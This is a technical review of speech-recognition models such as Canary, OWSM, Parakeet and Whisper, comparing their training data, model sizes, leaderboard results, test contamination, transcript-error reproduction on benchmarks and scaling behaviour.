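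Web audio often comes with faulty transcripts, and a few languages and sources supply most of it. A model trained on all of it therefore spends much of its training on similar recordings and some of it on learning transcription errors. If developers check the transcripts, balance the sources and use a network designed for speech, the model should learn more from each hour of audio. Training also takes less computing. Canary, for example, was trained in less than two days on 128 graphics processors.

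People often merge three claims that need different evidence: that a good recogniser needs fewer hours of audio, that it needs fewer parameters, and that its accuracy on standard tests carries over to unfamiliar audio. For example, a small model that performs well after training on an enormous dataset supports the claim about parameters but not the one about hours.

### How Canary works

Canary has one billion parameters and handles English, German, Spanish and French. Its encoder is a FastConformer, a Transformer with added convolutional layers that pick up short patterns in the sound. The encoder produces one position for every 80 milliseconds of audio, while Whisper's produces one for every 20, so 30 seconds become 375 positions instead of 1,500. Because a Transformer compares every position with every other, this cuts the number of comparisons to a sixteenth.

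The speech recognition data came to 81,500 hours, of which 63,400 were English. NVIDIA took 31,500 hours from public collections and the rest from its own. Another 4,800 hours paired English speech with German translations. All the translations in the training data were machine-generated.

The training program used the square-root rule from XLS-R to keep English and the largest collections from dominating. It applied the rule first to languages and then to the collections within each language, and multiplied the results. English had about ten times as much audio as German but appeared only about three times as often.

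Canary's developers also grouped recordings of similar length, which kept padding to about 3% of the training input. Whisper's training program pads every recording to 30 seconds. Finally, they added 300 hours of noise and other non-speech sound to Canary's training data, which reduced the spurious text Canary produced on recordings without speech from 96 characters per minute to 71. Whisper large-v3 produced 115.

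### Canary against Whisper and SeamlessM4T

Puvvada and colleagues tested each language on Common Voice, Multilingual LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli. Canary had the lowest word error rate (WER) on ten of the twelve test sets. The WERs given here are averages of the individual results.

| Language | Canary (1B) | Whisper large-v3 (1.5B) | SeamlessM4T version 2 (2.3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
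| German | 6.4% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| French | 5.3% | 8.0% | 6.7% |

In translation, SeamlessM4T scored higher than Canary on FLEURS and CoVoST 2, but lower on mExpresso, a dataset of expressive speech. Canary, which was trained without any human translations, also scored higher than Whisper on CoVoST 2 (40.6 BLEU versus 35.5 for French into English).

The transcription results favour Canary, because it was trained on recordings from all three collections in all four languages. A second test, on seven English sets, is fairer. Canary's error rate averaged 6.5% and Whisper's 7.2%. Of these sets, only LibriSpeech appears in Canary's list of public English training data, and without it Canary still averages 8.2% against Whisper's 8.8%. Whisper did better on company earnings calls (11.3% against 12.1%) and slightly better on GigaSpeech, a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts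 and YouTube. But NVIDIA has not described its 37,900 hours of in-house English in the same detail, so Canary may also have trained on recordings from some of the other sets.

Comparing total hours overstates how much less audio Canary used than Whisper, since Whisper's audio covers 99 languages. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the original Whisper's audio by language. The original Whisper had about seven times as much transcribed English as Canary, but only about twice as much German, Spanish and French combined (about 34,000 hours, compared with Canary's 17,800).

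### Rebuilding Whisper from public collections

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a version of Whisper whose training data anyone could inspect, so they trained their Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM) on public datasets. The first version used 38,000 hours of audio. The third used 180,000 hours in 151 languages, about a quarter of the hours used to train the original Whisper. OWSM version 3 has 889 million parameters, so the closest comparison is Whisper medium, with 769 million.

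| English test | Whisper medium | OWSM version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Switchboard calls | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| TED talks | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Common Voice | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| VoxPopuli | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| FLEURS | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 2.9% | 13.4% |

OWSM beat Whisper on half the test sets after training on a sixth as much English audio. But its training data included recordings from all seven collections the test sets came from, and Whisper still did better on the other half. On unsegmented TED talks, which OWSM had to transcribe in successive 30-second windows, its error rate was 9.2%, compared with 3.8% for Whisper.

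OWSM transcribed the *Wall Street Journal* collection badly because the collection's training transcripts are in capital letters. The model learned to recognise the collection by its sound and write its transcripts in capitals too, but it had seen little text in capitals. Whisper's developers had warned about this kind of collection-specific behaviour, and combining many collections did not prevent it.

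OWSM's results in other languages depended heavily on how many public recordings were available. With 16,000 hours of Chinese training data, it had a character error rate of 7.1%, compared with 15.7% for Whisper medium. Its word error rate in Polish, for which it had only 300 hours, was 37.0%, compared with 6.8% for Whisper, which had 4,300 hours.

*OWSM v3.1* (2024) replaced the encoder with a better one while using the same amount of training data. This improved results on the vast majority of test sets and made the model up to 25% faster. It still trailed Whisper large-v3 in NVIDIA's comparison, with average error rates of 8.1% against 6.6% in English and 12.7% against 8.0% in French.

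The project eventually caught up with Whisper on some tests by using more data and larger models. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) doubled the audio to 360,000 hours and trained models of up to 18 billion parameters. The largest, with more than ten times Whisper's parameters, beat Whisper large-v3 in Mandarin and Japanese and equalled it on LibriSpeech test-clean, but did worse in Korean, with an error rate of 15.0% against 13.4%. Public audio is also no longer scarce, at least in total, since *YODAS v3* (2026) offers over 1 million hours.

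### Granary and the return to large datasets

NVIDIA's datasets grew when the company moved beyond four languages. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025) started with 1.06 million hours of public audio in 25 European languages and kept 643,000. Whisper large-v3 produced most of the transcripts, so the curated dataset depends on the web-scale model it was meant to improve on.

Much of the work therefore went into catching Whisper's mistakes:

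1. Whisper processed each recording twice, first to identify the language and then to transcribe it. The developers dropped recordings whose language did not match the label.
2. They removed transcripts with repeated phrases, implausibly long words or stock phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as a subtitle credit for the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada.
3. They removed transcripts with too many or too few characters for the length of the audio.
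4. A language model corrected punctuation and capitals. If its version differed from Whisper's by more than 5% of characters, they kept Whisper's.

Koluguri and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter recogniser on 14,000 hours of Granary's English parliamentary speech and compared it with one trained on 23,500 hours from the same source, which an earlier project had cleaned less strictly. The recogniser trained on the smaller set averaged 12.6% error on the leaderboard's English tests, against 12.7% for the other. It did better on FLEURS (13.9% against 15.8%) and slightly worse on Common Voice. Stricter cleaning thus made up for the loss of about 40% of the hours. Some of the benefit probably came from better transcripts, because Granary's method also restored sentences that the earlier one had cut off.

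*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes two later models. The new Canary had 1.7 million hours of training data, twenty times as much as the original, though this total counts recordings again when they appear with translations. Parakeet, which only transcribes, used about 660,000 hours, nearly as many as the first Whisper. It has 600 million parameters, and its transducer also predicts how long each token lasts, so it can skip ahead through the audio.

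For most of the 25 languages, over 95% of the transcribed speech came from the European Parliament. Sekoyan and colleagues could not discard it without losing 15 languages, so they rebalanced the data at the end by fine-tuning Canary on about 15,000 selected hours, with 200 hours for each language and translation direction except English transcription. Canary's error on FLEURS fell from 11.0% to 8.7%, and its average error on English fell from 8.4% to 7.2%.

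However, the error on CoVoST 2, where volunteers read short sentences, rose from 8.3% to 10.3%. Sekoyan and colleagues suspect that the clean selection had biased the model towards clear speech. When they shifted the mixture gradually instead of all at once, the CoVoST 2 error was 8.9% and the FLEURS error fell further, to 8.4%. In this experiment, a small curated set worked well as a supplement to a very large one, used at the end of training.

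On the Open ASR Leaderboard's English tests, the new Canary is less accurate than the original, with a word error rate of 7.15% against 6.50%. Srivastav and colleagues attribute this to the new model's wider range of languages. Canary's original 86,000 hours are enough for a developer who wants four languages with plentiful recordings, but nobody has matched Whisper across its 99 languages with a dataset that small. In October 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released a second version of Granary and a new recogniser, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe.

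### Compact models in 2026

The case for fewer parameters is stronger. These are the leaderboard's average WERs as of 27 March 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Languages | Short English | Long English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 2 billion | 14 | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 | 1 billion | 6 | 5.52% | – |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen | 2.5 billion | 1 | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | 52 | 5.76% | – |
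| NVIDIA Parakeet, version 2 | 0.6 billion | 1 | 6.05% | – |
| NVIDIA Parakeet, version 3 | 0.6 billion | 25 | 6.32% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 24 billion | 8 | 6.62% | – |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.55 billion | 99 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

Parakeet version 3 makes fewer errors than Whisper with about 40% of the parameters. On short English recordings, it also makes fewer errors than Voxtral Small, which has forty times as many parameters. On the leaderboard's five other European languages, it ties with Whisper at an error rate of 4.81%. Size still helps when the design and data stay the same. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, going from 0.25 billion to 9 billion parameters nearly halved the error rate on English. Compact models have made up for their size with better designs and training data, and most also cover far fewer languages than Whisper.

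Curated training sets are not necessarily smaller. Cohere (2026) trained Transcribe on 500,000 hours of curated audio plus synthetic data. It put more than 90% of the model's parameters in a FastConformer encoder and kept the decoder small, as OpenAI did with Whisper large-v3-turbo.

On 7 December 2026 Cohere released Transcribe 2 and a 450-million-parameter version called Nano. Like the original Transcribe, Transcribe 2 has 2 billion parameters and covers 14 languages. Faisal (2026), in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard*, reports English averages of 4.39% for Transcribe 2, which ranks first among open models and third overall, and 5.22% for Nano. The original Transcribe averages 6.26% in the same ranking but scored 5.42% in March, so the averages from the two dates are not comparable. Within the December ranking, Nano beats the original Transcribe,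 which is more than four times its size.

Rumble-2-Flash, from the Dutch startup Reson8, has 500 million parameters and supports more than 40 languages. 't Hart writes in *Rumble-2-Flash* (2026) that it "competes with models 3-60x its size". The top of that range corresponds to NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe. Reson8 reports that the two models performed equally well on 302 hours of call-centre recordings, but らぼまる cautions in *Rumble-2-Flash、0.5B音声認識モデルで40言語超に対応* (2026) that this is only one benchmark.

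### Do the gains carry over?

These models' lead on unfamiliar audio is much less certain. In March, Cohere Transcribe was 2 points ahead of Whisper large-v3 on average across eight English test sets. About 70% of that lead came from AMI's meetings, where it had 8.2% against Whisper's 16.0%, and VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches, where it had 5.9% against 9.5%. Both collections offer public training recordings. On the other six sets, Cohere Transcribe averaged 4.9% and Whisper 5.7%, and Whisper was slightly ahead on financial meetings. Cohere says it checked for overlap between its training and test audio, but that check would not remove the advantage of training on other recordings from the same collection.

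Some models' leads over Whisper also disappear when the material changes. Canary Qwen is nearly 2 points better than Whisper on short English recordings but equal to it on long ones. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet version 3 on 300 workplace clips containing details such as phone numbers and file paths. Parakeet lost its usual lead, as both models got about 10% of words wrong. Whisper preserved 87.3% of the important details, compared with 78.8% for Parakeet.

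High scores may partly reflect memorised test data. When Hume AI examined 11 open recognisers, several of the top scorers reproduced transcripts from LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli even when the audio contradicted them.

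## The case that the tests overstate robustness

A sceptic can accept every error rate OpenAI published for Whisper and still doubt that the model is robust. It was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio that almost certainly included lectures, audiobooks, interviews and meetings, so good scores on public collections of the same kinds of speech may show only that the training data covered similar material. Zero-shot testing doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit how closely the training audio can resemble the tests.

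On this view, a high average over many datasets measures coverage. That is useful to anyone whose recordings resemble captioned speech posted online, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on other kinds of speech. Using many tests does not resolve this, because some of them are closely related. Of the thirteen English datasets on which Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, two contain the same meetings recorded through different microphones, two contain telephone calls, and one, Artie, is a subset of another, Common Voice.

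### The models chosen for comparison

Whisper's 55.2% reduction in errors against wav2vec 2.0 may reflect wav2vec 2.0's narrow training on LibriSpeech more than any special quality of Whisper. Radford and colleagues' full results allow comparisons with other models. The last column gives the average WER on the thirteen other sets.

| Model | Test-clean | Other thirteen sets |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain recurrent network, trained on LibriSpeech | 3.0% | 46.3% |
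| wav2vec 2.0, trained on LibriSpeech | 2.7% | 29.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, pre-trained on more varied audio | 2.6% | 23.7% |
| NVIDIA network, trained on mixed collections | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 2.7% | 12.8% |

The third model is the large one from Hsu and colleagues' experiments, also fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. It matches Whisper on test-clean about as closely as the model in the published comparison does. OpenAI's formula gives Whisper an error reduction of about 44% relative to this third model.

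NVIDIA's network does better than Whisper on nine of the thirteen sets. Whisper does better on TED talks, FLEURS, distant-microphone meetings and the dinner parties in CHiME-6, where it leads NVIDIA's network by 5 points and wav2vec 2.0 trained only on LibriSpeech by 40. NVIDIA's training data may have matched several of the tests, so the near-tie may be a better result for Whisper than it looks.

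OpenAI can fairly reply that the table supports its complaint that training on one collection produces fragile models. But the original comparison cannot show that avoiding this fragility requires hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio, since a mixture of existing collections did about as well on these tests.

### The choice of reference set

The second objection is that the size of Whisper's effective robustness depends on which baseline models are used. Effective robustness is a model's distance above a line fitted to those baselines. Image classifiers lie close to such a line, but speech models scatter. The three LibriSpeech models in the table are within 0.4 percentage points of each other on test-clean, yet their average error rates on the other datasets range from 23.7% to 46.3%. Whisper would still beat the prediction with any of these three as the baseline.

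When models have different training data, which ones appear more robust can depend on the reference test set, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using the same shifted test for both. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the reference set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was drawn from YFCC.

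The reason is simple. A model does worse on a reference set that is unlike its training data, so the line predicts a low score for it on the shifted set too. It then beats the low prediction. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from two reference sets at once, one for each kind of training data:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

*x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets. The logit function, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and expit is its inverse. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from fitting the formula to about a hundred models, some trained on mixtures of the two sources. Effective robustness is now the distance from a plane instead of a line. The table gives averages over four shifted test sets, in percentage points. LAION is another collection of captioned web images.

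| Image models | One reference set | Two reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Trained on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP, larger public models trained on LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |

The better fit suggests that this is more than an artifact of the calculation. On a test made of sketches, one reference set explained 28% of the variation in accuracy among the models in the LAION comparison, and two together explained 94%.

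On LibriSpeech, Whisper is in the same position as the LAION models. The audiobooks resemble the baselines' training data more than Whisper's, so some of Whisper's apparent robustness must come from the choice of reference set. It is hard to say how much, because Shi and colleagues tested only images and their method requires full knowledge of every model's training data, which OpenAI has not released. Researchers could try the method on Ngo and colleagues' published web dataset, but they would need a carefully transcribed test set from the same source and many more models.

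Even a result of zero would not change Whisper's error rates. It would mean, as the sceptic claims about coverage, that web training made more kinds of audio familiar to the model without improving how it handled audio that was still unfamiliar. A user choosing a recogniser might not mind.

### Overlap between training and test data

The test recordings might also have been in Whisper's training data. OpenAI's developers describe removing overlaps with only one test collection, TED-LIUM. Other tests use European Parliament speeches, earnings calls and public-domain audiobooks, which are easy to find online.

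Copied test recordings are unlikely to explain Whisper's results. The best evidence is a replication by Ngo and colleagues, who removed close matches with the test transcripts from their web data and still came within half a point of Whisper on short English recordings.

However, *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) points out that speech researchers, including Ngo and colleagues, mostly check for overlap in the text, not the audio. Web transcripts are often wrong, so this check could miss a test recording with a bad caption. Removing copies also leaves in recordings that merely resemble the tests.

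Many newer recognisers carry another risk: they use a large language model as the decoder, and that model may have seen the test text in training. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a text collection widely used to train language models. They found the text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 validation and test recordings, and of 10,388 of the 32,796 in English Common Voice. The Pile draws on Project Gutenberg, which supplied the books read aloud for LibriSpeech, and on Wikipedia, the source of many Common Voice sentences.

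To measure the effect, the team trained pairs of language models from scratch, adding 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences to the training text of one model in each pair. They then connected the models to a speech encoder. The recogniser with the contaminated 6.9-billion-parameter model assigned the leaked sentences a higher probability, but its error rates changed little. The WER for leaked sentences fell from 3.9% to 3.5% on test-clean, where it fell almost as much for sentences that had not leaked, and rose slightly on test-other. Leaked text alone probably does not account for large leads, though the effect on probabilities was strongest in the biggest model tested, and commercial models train on far more text.

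### Learning a test's mistakes

A model can also score better on a test by learning the patterns in a dataset's transcripts, including their errors. VoxPopuli's transcripts of the European Parliament regularly omit the opening words of "Thank you, Mr President", so a recogniser that correctly includes them is penalised.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI (2026) used such errors as a test. They flagged 1,113 places, across 40% of the test clips, where four recognisers unanimously disagreed with the official transcript. In a subset that people had checked, 93% of the flagged corrections matched human ones. The researchers then counted how often each of the 11 open models reproduced the official transcript's error. They repeated the count after adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip, and again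 on parliamentary recordings from June 2026, which no model could have trained on.

| Model | VoxPopuli | With conversation added | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet, version 2 | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-ASR (0.6B) | 9% | 4% | 9% |
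| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli were also the six that most often reproduced mistakes in its transcripts. Five are in the table, and the sixth is Boson AI's Higgs Audio. In one clip the speaker says "one thousand six hundred amendments", but the official transcript has "1 amendments". The team's summary, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird), reports that Cohere's model wrote "1 amendments" and Whisper wrote "1,600".

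The second column shows that most of these models wrote the correct words when a stretch of ordinary conversation followed the clip. This rules out simple mishearing, because the models could recognise the words and were responding to something else in the sound. The results are less clear on the new recordings, where Phi-4 reproduced errors just as often as on VoxPopuli and Whisper did so more often.

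In a second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced the numbers in recordings. The top models still supplied the right number in up to about 40% of LibriSpeech cases. A third test used phrases that sound the same but can be spelled two ways, such as "any one" in some LibriSpeech transcripts and "anyone" in others. Eight of the 11 models matched the expected spelling more reliably than random alternation would.

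The flagged errors affect about 3% of VoxPopuli's words, so a model that reproduces 30% of them gains roughly 0.8 points on that set over one that reproduces 2%. Cohere's lead over Whisper there was 3.6 points in March, so most of it must have another source. Averaged over the eight sets in the Open ASR Leaderboard's English score, the gain is about 0.1 points, but that was also the gap between first and third place in March. Reproducing errors from other collections in a similar way would increase the gain.

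Lebryk and colleagues do not know how the models learned these behaviours. Some of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in its training recordings, but models reproduced errors no more often for those speakers than for others. Outside the benchmark, the models mostly transcribed what was said, so these behaviours seem to inflate scores without making ordinary transcription worse. The researchers note that most of the worst-affected models had trained on less than a million hours, while Qwen3-ASR had trained on 40 million. This evidence therefore counts more against compact models' lead over Whisper than against Whisper itself.

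### The dispute over the text normaliser

Whisper's developers also wrote the English text normaliser used in scoring it. The normaliser deletes fillers such as "um" and anything in brackets, expands contractions, turns numbers into digits and changes British spellings to American ones. They built it by looking for cases where the plain WER penalised Whisper for a harmless difference, and they warned that the normaliser might suit Whisper's style better than other models'.

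To check, they rescored the models with a normaliser from an independent project, FairSpeech. On most datasets, the choice of program helped Whisper and its competitors about equally. On three it favoured Whisper:

- **CallHome and Switchboard.** The reference transcripts of these telephone calls contain many contractions. OpenAI's program treats "you're" and "you are" as the same, and FairSpeech's does not.
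- ***Wall Street Journal*.** The readings are full of sums of money. OpenAI's program accepts "$68 million" for "sixty-eight million dollars".

In both cases OpenAI's program seems to score the output more fairly, since the model has recognised the words correctly. LibriSpeech-trained models gain less from the number rule because they were trained on transcripts that spell numbers out. The dispute also has little effect on the headline result, since leaving out all three sets raises Whisper's average reduction in errors over wav2vec 2.0 from 55.2% to 56.8%.

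The normaliser matters more now than it did in 2022, because the Open ASR Leaderboard scores English with a close copy of it. It deletes fillers, so a model that transcribes every "um" gets no credit for doing so. Models also differ in style, as some remove repeated words and false starts, and Srivastav and colleagues suggest testing word-for-word transcription separately.

### How the Open ASR Leaderboard works

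Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs the leaderboard. The leaderboard's English tests derive from *ESB* (2022), a benchmark that Gandhi, von Platen and Rush introduced because many recognisers needed separate tuning for each dataset. Developers submit their code and their own scores, and the organisers rerun the code before listing a model. Rerunning the code guards against misreported scores, but not against training on material that resembles the tests.

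The main English ranking uses eight sets, cut into clips of at most about 30 seconds.

| Test set | Material | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Audiobooks, harder speakers | 5.1 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 5 |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 |
| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 5 |
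| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 |
| AMI | Work meetings | 9 |

Each set counts equally, so three hours of TED talks weigh as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. Audiobooks from LibriSpeech make up a quarter of the score, and business calls and meetings about finance make up another quarter. No set consists of private telephone calls or speech in a noisy home. An 8-point improvement on AMI alone lowers the average by one point, and an average one point higher would have pushed March's leader out of the top ten.

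The ranking of models changes with the length and language of the recordings. Rev AI's Fusion had an average error of 7.12% on short English clips in March, well behind Cohere Transcribe's 5.42%, but it was slightly ahead on long recordings, with 9.54% against 9.73%. Meta's largest Omnilingual model ranked 53rd on short English clips, the highest of any model with a self-supervised encoder, but it beat Whisper large-v3 on the five other European languages, with an error of 4.39% against 4.81%.

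Averages from different dates may not be comparable either. The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* reported an average of 5.04% for Fusion on long recordings, about half its March figure. The most likely reason is that the organisers had since added CORAAL's interviews, which are much harder for most models.

### Hidden test sets

Srivastav and colleagues first tried to guard against contamination by including in each track at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use. This relies on developers respecting the licence. In May 2026 the organisers added recordings that outsiders cannot download, as Hugging Face explained in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). The data companies Appen and DataoceanAI supplied these recordings, about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English in American, British, Australian,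 Canadian and Indian accents.

The leaderboard publishes averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set, so developers cannot tell which set to aim at. The two companies' recordings count equally in the overall private average, which limits the benefit of buying training data from one of them. Hugging Face asked both companies not to sell the test recordings to clients, but it concedes that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a model.

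For that reason, the private sets do not count towards the default ranking. Visitors can switch them on, and a column then shows how many places each model gains or loses. So a developer can still advertise first place on the public tests alone. After Lebryk and colleagues' study, the site added a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors and how well it matches each collection's spelling.

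In June 2026, Hugging Face and the acoustics company Treble Technologies opened a separate leaderboard for speech recorded from across a room. Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* runs each submitted model on a hidden test set that includes close microphones, echoing rooms, background noise and moving speakers, and shows how the ranking changes from the easiest condition to the hardest. According to *FFASR Leaderboard*, error rates for distant speech in heavy noise are consistently several times those for the same speech recorded close up. Hiding the recordings prevents leakage, but much of the test uses simulated rooms, and it remains unclear how well these match real ones.

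### What a claim of first place establishes

On 3 December 2026 Microsoft released a transcription model for 65 languages, which it announced as "No. 1 on FLEURS", with an average WER of 4.5%. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* lists four models that the new one beat: ElevenLabs' Scribe v3, Google's Gemini-3.5-Transcribe, OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and Whisper large-v3. FLEURS consists of Wikipedia sentences read aloud by volunteers, so if the measurements are right, the model is more accurate than those four at transcribing that kind of speech.

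The claim covers only the models in the comparison. FLEURS is a public collection with its own training recordings, and Microsoft does not say whether it used them. Microsoft also leaves Serbian out of its average, because some models write it in Cyrillic and others in Latin letters. The exclusion is sensible, but it is one more choice that another tester might make differently.

The 4.5% is not directly comparable with most published figures either. Microsoft calculated a WER for each recording and averaged the results, whereas the usual method divides total errors by total words. Suppose a model gets one word wrong in a two-word recording and none wrong in an eighteen-word recording. Averaging the two rates gives 25%, but the usual method counts one error in twenty words, or 5%.

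The same announcement includes better evidence. Microsoft's model also ranks first on an outside leaderboard from DavidAI, which uses unscripted conversations between native speakers in 21 languages. These conversations are much closer to what customers will record, and Microsoft did not design the test. But 44 of the 65 supported languages still have no result on conversation.

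## How much data, model size and data quality each contribute

The models compared so far differ in training audio, size and design all at once, so we cannot tell from their scores how much each contributes. Several groups have therefore trained families of models that differ in only one respect.

### Whisper trained on less data

Radford and colleagues trained the medium version of Whisper, with 769 million parameters, on samples of 0.5% to 8% of OpenAI's web audio and compared the resulting models with one trained on all of it. The table gives the average WER on 12 English datasets, the average WER across languages on FLEURS, and the BLEU score for translation into English on CoVoST 2.

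| Hours of training audio | English WER | Multilingual WER | Translation BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% | 24.8 |

The first 16-fold increase in data, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, removed nearly two thirds of the English errors and about three fifths of the multilingual ones. A further 12.5-fold increase, which added 627,000 hours, removed only 20% of the remaining multilingual errors and 9% of the remaining English ones, lowering the English error rate by one percentage point.

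Translation needed more audio to get started. With 6,811 hours or less, the model could barely translate at all.

Radford and colleagues offer two explanations for the slowdown. The medium model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to use so much audio. Or more data may no longer improve speech recognition much, especially in English, where the model was approaching human accuracy. Large-v3 improved only slightly on large-v2 in English. Both are larger than medium, so this favours the second explanation, though most of large-v3's extra transcripts were machine-made.

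### A rule for comparing languages, not datasets

Whisper's training audio is spread very unevenly over its languages, and the languages with more transcribed speech have lower error rates on FLEURS. Radford and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each language's WER against the logarithm of its training hours. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit). According to the line, the error rate halves for every 16-fold increase in hours *h*:

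$$\mathrm{WER} \propto h^{-0.25}, \qquad 16^{-0.25} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

It is tempting to use this rule to forecast what a larger dataset would do. Starting from the 36.4% multilingual error at 54,486 hours, the rule predicts this for the full dataset:

$$36.4\% \times 12.5^{-0.25} \approx 19\%$$

The model got 29.2%. For smaller datasets, the rule is instead too pessimistic. Starting from 92.4% at 3,405 hours, it predicts 46% at 54,486 hours, ten points worse than the actual result.

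The rule fails because it compares languages within one finished model, where they share the same network and the same English training data. Shrinking the whole dataset reduces both a language's own recordings and the help it gets from other languages, so errors rise faster than the rule predicts. Enlarging the dataset gives every language more audio, but they must all still share the same 769 million parameters.

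Most of the languages with plenty of data are related to one another. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, which are only distantly related to them and have their own scripts, did much worse than their hours of data predict. Similarity between languages may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of data. For translation, the hours per language explained far less of the variation in performance (R² = 0.24), partly because of labelling errors such as audio mislabelled as Welsh.

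In experiments on single languages, the benefit of more data varies with both the language and the model. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), fine-tuning XLS-R on 400 hours of Swahili instead of 50 cut its WER from 26.4% to 11.4%. If WER halved with each 16-fold increase in data, it would have fallen only to 15.7%. In Luganda, going from 100 to 200 hours cut WER only from 42.8% to 40.5%. With the same increase in Swahili data as XLS-R, w2v-BERT improved only from 24.5% to 18.5%.

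*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a second study of African languages, found that the amount of training data at which gains level off depends on the model. Tripling the data from 150 to 450 hours lowered the character error rate of Meta's MMS by only 0.7 points on average across six languages. Microsoft's Phi-4 kept improving up to 300 hours in five of the languages, by 4.4 points on average, but got 5 points worse in Swahili.

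### What a larger model adds

As OpenAI made Whisper larger, multilingual recognition, translation and language identification kept improving, but English recognition levelled off. In tests by Ngo and colleagues on short English recordings, Whisper's average WER fell from 20.1% for the tiny version to 13.7% for small and 12.4% for medium. The first large version, which has twice as many parameters as medium, got 12.2%.

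Chen and colleagues tested size over a much wider range in their OWLS project. They trained seven models, from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages and with the same settings. They then fitted a power law to the results in each language:

$$\mathrm{WER}(N) = \beta N^{\alpha}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, and β and α are constants estimated from the results. Because α is negative, each doubling of the parameter count removes the same fraction of errors. For example, the average English WER on six test sets fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% at 9 billion. That implies an α of about −0.18, or 12% fewer errors per doubling.

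Model size predicted error rates within a language very closely (R² about 0.95), while the amount of training data in each language predicted error rates across languages much less well (about 0.5). The size curves are easier to fit because each has only seven points, all from one language. The data curve has to cover 102 languages that differ in spelling and in how closely their training recordings match the test. Spanish and Italian, which are spelled much as they sound, often had lower error rates than English and French despite having less training data. The R² of 0.95 shows that the gains from size are regular, which is useful for planning, but it does not show that they are large or that size matters more than data.

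The gains from larger models also shrink as the models grow. At the average rate for English, going from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters should have removed 24% of the errors, but it removed only 11.3%. Doubling the model to 18 billion lowered the Korean error rate from 15.8% to 15.2%, left Mandarin unchanged at 4.8%, and slightly raised the rates on LibriSpeech test-clean and in Japanese. The scaling formula leaves out the errors that no model can avoid, so it cannot hold indefinitely.

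Larger models helped most in languages with little training data. In the 50 languages with the least data, under 35 hours each, average WER fell from 59% at 1 billion parameters to 45% at 9 billion.

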